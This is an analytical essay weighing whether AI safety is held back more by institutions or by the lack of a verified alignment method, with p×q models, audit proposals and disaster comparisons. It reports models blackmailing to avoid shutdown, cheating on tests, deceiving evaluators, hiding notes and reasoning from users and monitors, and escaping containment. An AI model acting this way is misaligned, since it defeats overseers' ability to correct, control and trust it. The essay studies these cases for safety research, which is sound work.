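Six months before the Hugging Face breach, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed that independent experts check the safety and security claims of the leading AI companies. The auditors would see confidential information, including training methods and records of how the company makes decisions, and would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. At present, AI companies largely judge themselves, much as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

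The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice and is the recommended minimum for all advanced developers. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access and less reliance on what companies say. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The proposal describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible and recommends research to make them so. It also warns that audits could become a box-ticking exercise and calls for a body to supervise the auditors.

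An audit that covered internal testing might well have caught the containment failures. An auditor who asked which tests OpenAI monitored would have found the gap, and one who checked Irregular's network would have found it open. The fourth Anthropic incident was discovered only because the company was preparing records for outsiders. But nobody had tried audits of this depth on an AI company, so this known fix was still unverified.

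METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how far outside scrutiny had come by August. Its team spent a total of six days there and received about 1,300 full records of agents at work. The team took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. METR says that OpenAI's response and planned repairs were out of scope, and that OpenAI could remove confidential information and set the dates under review. By contrast, an airline does not choose which days the NTSB examines when it investigates a crash. While drafting, METR's team considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for deeper investigations into the causes of such incidents, in which researchers could re-run the models, interview staff and search the training data.

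Companies and governments have taken some steps towards audits. Anthropic committed in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord with the White House that provides for outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court.

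Audits can do less about misbehaviour, because auditors can't predict how a model will behave outside the tests any better than the companies can. Anthropic had full access to its own models and strong reasons to look for such problems before release, but its checks still missed how far Claude Mythos 5's misbehaviour would go.

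## Whether the cases support the claim when AI has no verified remedy

AI companies could have contained their models better in 2026, but no reliable remedy for the misbehaviour itself existed. Anyone who concludes from past disasters that institutions are the main obstacle to safe AI has to assume that such a remedy exists or soon will.

### The missing premise

The argument usually runs as follows:

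1. Before many disasters, somebody had proposed a fix that would have worked, and institutions failed to adopt it.
2. AI companies and their regulators work under similar pressures.
3. They will therefore probably fail to adopt a fix for misaligned AI.
4. So institutions are holding AI safety back, and a lack of technical knowledge is not.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3. A company can only fail to adopt a fix that exists, so the conclusion also needs the premise that researchers have found a working alignment method or will find one in time. The history of cars, reactors and swaps is no evidence for that premise.

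Safety depends on p × q, where p is again the chance that researchers find a working method in time and q is the chance that developers then adopt it. The older disasters are in the collection because somebody had a fix, so p was close to 1 in all of them.

The search for an AIDS vaccine would not appear in a collection of known fixes that institutions did not adopt. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments, companies and charities have wanted one ever since, but four decades of research have not produced one that works.

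Suppose the chance of finding a verified remedy, p, is 0.3, and the chance that institutions then adopt it, q, is 0.8. Raising p by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the chance of a good outcome, while raising q by 0.1 adds only 0.03. Past disasters can persuade someone that q is lower than they thought, though adoption rates vary widely between fields. But someone who cuts their estimate of q to 0.5 after reading about the 737 MAX, and still thinks p is 0.3, should still expect a 0.1 increase in p to help more than the same increase in q.

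### What developers claim for current methods

Some researchers think p is already high. One of the most optimistic accounts is *Alignment is not solved* (2026) by Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. He recalls that in early 2025 several companies' models were cheating on programming tests and deceiving people in evaluations, and that most would blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. He was worried enough to write an internal memo, which he now thinks aged badly.

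Leike's main evidence is automated auditing. An auditor model puts the model being tested in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and another model judges what it does. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as the best of them. Simple changes often worked. After Anthropic added training examples aimed at the blackmail problem, that kind of behaviour fell almost to zero and was still there when he wrote.

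Others have become more confident too. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment makes no further progress. One reason for this optimism is that language models pick up a good understanding of human values from vast amounts of human writing. Ten years ago many researchers expected powerful AI to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, which would have taught it much less about people.

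*An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the two main kinds of alignment training and how each fails. In one, a judge, usually another AI, rewards the model for actions that follow a written set of principles. This works well on average, but it depends on training having covered situations like the one the model is in. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against tricking people but broke other limits they should have inferred from their training.

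The other kind of training relies on what models learn from text, for example by adding writing that encourages good behaviour. The effect can wear off if later training rewards the model strongly enough for reaching very hard goals, because the model can learn to distort its good-sounding reasoning to allow whatever the goal requires. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in a recent incident with another company's model. Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's hacking tests fits his description.

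### Why no method counts as verified

The danger here is a system more capable than any that exists, so nobody can yet test a method on it. Past engineers faced a milder version of this problem. The shuttle's redesigned joint had worked on a different booster case, and synthetic airspeed had worked on the 787 but not on a 737. But those engineers could measure the differences between boosters or aircraft, and they understood the physics that applied to both. Pachocki writes that AI researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

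*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Evan Hubinger, 2025) explains why success so far may not last. Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, and he considers most current models fairly well aligned. But for now his team can read the record of what a model did and see whether it misbehaved. Once a system does things too complex for people to follow, they can no longer tell good behaviour from bad, so they can't correct the system. Leike agrees that alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode". Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to oversee hard tasks that have no clear right answer, and he says it made little progress.

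Hubinger also expects misaligned models to become better at hiding. A language model can play many characters. A weak model plays a superintelligent machine badly, so training favours simpler characters, such as the scheming computers of science fiction. A stronger model could play the superintelligent machine well, and training would then start to favour that character. If the character were misaligned, it would be much harder to catch than a model that writes down its plan to blackmail someone. Existing models already make crude attempts at concealment. Business Today's *From rogue uploads to hallucinated data* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had written itself hidden notes during development, some with instructions to conceal its mistakes from users.

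In early 2024 Hubinger estimated the chance that each of three problems would prove catastrophic. He has since lowered his estimate for one of them, that a model becomes misaligned just from learning to predict text, from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent. His highest estimate, 20–25 per cent, was for training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, where gathering money and influence helps a system succeed. In late 2025 he thought companies had done too little of this training to learn much about it. The good news since 2024 therefore concerns a danger he never thought was the main one.

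Even for an existing model, a clean test result does not rule out frequent misbehaviour in use. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day would misbehave about 3,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model cannot recognise them. Anthropic found and removed training data that had made one model much better at recognising tests. Leike thinks such recognition explains only a small part of the improvement he describes. A more capable successor, though, would have to be tested again from the start.

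Alignment improvements do not always carry over from one model to the next. Pachocki wrote on 6 September that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal later that month that the shelved successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests and was more deceptive about what it had and had not done.

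OpenAI checks alignment mainly by monitoring the reasoning that its models write out, and this method is also becoming less reliable. The company avoids rewarding or punishing a model for that reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. But Pachocki reports that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any reasoning down.

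OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". OpenAI therefore trains its most advanced models without live internet access and regularly has its strongest models try to break out.

The most promising way to verify methods is probably to test them on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, known as model organisms. Because the researchers know what is wrong with such a model, they can check whether a method finds or removes the fault. Hubinger expects the best future evidence for a training method to come from careful tests of this kind. But a planted fault may differ from one that develops by itself in a more capable system.

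### If alignment turns out to be easy

The Anthropic researcher Chris Olah drew a graph of how hard alignment might be, using well-known problems for comparison. The steam engine is near the easy end, followed by the Apollo programme, and P versus NP is much further along. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, has been open since 1971. Hubinger thinks there is still a real possibility that alignment is about as hard as Apollo.

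If developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, he places alignment near the steam engine in difficulty. He accepts that they could still fail, which would be "particularly embarrassing", but he does not expect them to. The older disasters bear most directly on AI in this case, and they are a reason to doubt his confidence. General Motors' switch, Equifax's patch and Boeing's second sensor were all easy technical problems. Steam boilers themselves went on exploding throughout the nineteenth century, and in 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. American engineers published a national boiler code ten years later, more than a century after high-pressure engines came into use.

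Rushing is the more obvious way to fail at an easy problem. A developer might know how to align its next system but skip months of necessary work because a competitor is close behind, or because its chief executive wants the power that would come from being first.

A careful developer could fail too. Suppose it finds and corrects every fault in a system slightly too weak to be dangerous, concludes that its methods work, and builds a much more capable system. The methods then fail for a reason that minor changes would fix. But the new system is capable enough to pass the tests that exposed its predecessor's faults, so nobody notices the problem until the system has escaped from its sandbox or the company has released it. The inventor Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot is said to have driven one of his early steam vehicles into a wall, but engineers could learn from an accident like that and build a better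 vehicle.

Haste lowers q, because the developer does not use a method that exists. The careful developer's failure lowers p, even though the problem is easy, because p is the chance of solving it before anyone needs the solution. Hubinger's confidence therefore depends on companies doing the work and on each system's faults becoming visible while people can still correct them. Past disasters are evidence only about whether companies will do the work.

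Anthropic's trouble in 2026 with faulty training tasks and with Mythos 5 is a warning about both.

### What NASA and air traffic control have that AI lacks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares judge AI companies by the standards of older safety fields in *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. One of their examples is American air traffic control, which handles more than 44,000 flights a day, with about one fatal accident a year over two decades. Investigators write nearly 200 pages about a single accident, and in one case traced the cause to a fatigue crack in one engine blade. Another example is NASA, which requires that a crewed launch have at most a 1 in 270 chance of killing the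 crew.

They also recall that some Manhattan Project scientists feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided he would leave if the chance was above 3 in a million, and the scientists could then calculate it. By contrast, Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at between 10 and 25 per cent. Even the lower figure is 27 times NASA's limit and more than 30,000 times Compton's.

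The comparison is damaging, although the organisations held up as models have also failed badly. Institutions in a mature field can still ignore what they know. NASA launched Challenger, and the shuttle programme lost two crews in 135 flights, about one in every 68. The FAA, which runs air traffic control, certified the 737 MAX.

People in those fields clearly understand how their systems work. To demonstrate a risk below 1 in 270 by testing alone, NASA would need about 800 flights in a row without a loss. It has never flown a crewed spacecraft nearly that often, so it works out the risk largely from what it knows about the parts and how they fail. An AI company could copy the 200-page accident report, but it could not trace a model's decision to its cause as investigators traced the engine failure to a cracked blade. Some of the carelessness that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is a choice,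 such as leaving tests unmonitored, but some is typical of engineering before a field has a theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that nobody could build superintelligence safely at present, however careful they were. Their criticism of AI companies therefore does not support the view that institutions are the bottleneck in adopting alignment methods. If p is close to 0, raising q achieves almost nothing.

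### Institutions and the search for a remedy

Defenders of the institutional view can reasonably reply that institutions also decide whether anyone looks for a fix, since they fund the research and decide how long researchers have before the next system arrives. The older cases include failures to look. Nobody completed the analysis that the Kurchatov Institute requested after the 1983 measurements, and Boeing did not test how pilots would react to several alarms at once.

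In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at Redwood Research, sorts possible futures by political will, which largely determines the time available for safety work. He imagines ten years of heavy investment and slow, controlled development if there is strong international cooperation. The US government acting with less support might secure one to three years, and a leading company acting alone might use a lead of two to nine months. With almost no institutional support, a small team inside a company would do what it could with limited computing power. Transformer reports that he thinks the risk of catastrophe from misalignment could fall to 7 per cent if governments cooperated and invested enough.

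The formula p × q can conceal this dependence. Suppose there is an even chance that institutions will turn out to be serious or careless about AI:

| Institutions | Chance of finding a method (p) | Chance of adopting it once found (q) | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Careless | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Unknown, with even odds | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

In the bottom row, q is 0.8 rather than the simple average of 0.6 because most discoveries happen where institutions are serious, and those institutions usually adopt what they find. The bottom row has the same numbers as the earlier example, in which research looked more valuable. But moving from careless to serious institutions would raise the chance of a good outcome from 3 to 45 per cent, which the overall values of p and q don't show.

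The reply succeeds against anyone who treats p as a fixed fact about science, but how much it shows depends on how hard the problem is. Political will mattered a great deal to Apollo but has mattered much less to P versus NP, which remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize offered since 2000. The studies that Boeing and the Soviet institutes skipped were also small, and competent people knew how to do them, whereas nobody knows how much work alignment needs.

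The reply also changes which evidence is relevant. A list of fixes that institutions ignored is poor support for the claim that they do too little research. Better evidence would be how quickly past research succeeded when governments gave it more money or time. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, makes a version of the claim about the future that does not depend on past disasters. According to Transformer, he thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer and will not do so without regulation.

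### Doubt as a reason not to act

An institution that turns down an unproven remedy is easier to defend than one that ignores a proven one. Banking regulators had some reason to hesitate over expected shortfall, and the rod limit proposed for Chernobyl in 1984 could have allowed an even smaller safety margin than the reactor had on the night of the accident. An obvious fix in AI might also make things worse. Punishing a model for writing that it plans to cheat might teach it to leave the plan out of its reasoning and cheat anyway, which is why OpenAI avoids this kind of training.

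Companies could raise such doubts sincerely or as an excuse, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. Research on testing would therefore help with q as well as p, because regulators can more easily require a method that can be shown to work. Pachocki considers the ability to test alignment methods arguably more important at present than the methods themselves.

Another response is to put the burden of proof on developers, so that doubt about safety counts against going ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Industries with dangerous equipment have long relied on such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing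 any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

If nobody can make the case, the developer has to wait, which requires no alignment method. Waiting is the closest equivalent in AI to grounding the 737 MAX. Let r be the chance that developers hold back when no working method exists. The chance of avoiding disaster is then p × q + (1 − p) × r. With p at 0.3, q at 0.8 and r at 0.1, the result is 0.31. Raising r by 0.1 adds 0.07, as much as raising p by 0.1 and more than twice as much as raising q by 0.1. The smaller p is, the more r matters. A person who thinks alignment is very hard therefore has a strong reason to care about institutions' power to stop development, rather than their record of adopting fixes.

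The older cases offer limited guidance about r. Waiting would cost an AI company far more than a new ignition switch cost General Motors, and a company that waits alone may fall behind. Pachocki hopes that slowdowns become common until companies share safety standards. But he says the strongest argument he knows for continuing to train more capable models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI built by others.

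### Fixes that come after a disaster

In most of the older cases, institutions adopted the fix only after a disaster. Barkett and colleagues point out that mature industries developed their safety norms over decades, often after accidents, and that AI has no comparable standard. If the first serious failure of a very powerful AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it.

Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can fail many times and still recover. He doubts that any single model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because new models are extremely expensive and improve fairly slowly during training, and progress from one model to the next has been smooth. Some evidence suggests that companies learn from small failures. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had built tests from real incidents, and that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in use.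 For example, it had found that its models tended to forget their instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer.

This hope is reasonable for faults that people notice but weaker for faults that a system hides, which Hubinger expects to become more common. Garriga-Alonso's argument also depends on smooth progress, but Pachocki expects the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as recent ones, with AI systems doing more of their own development.

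Learning can also be too slow when society survives the first accident. The second 737 MAX crashed while Boeing was still rewriting the software that had brought down the first. AI developers may also have little time to learn between models, since OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra.
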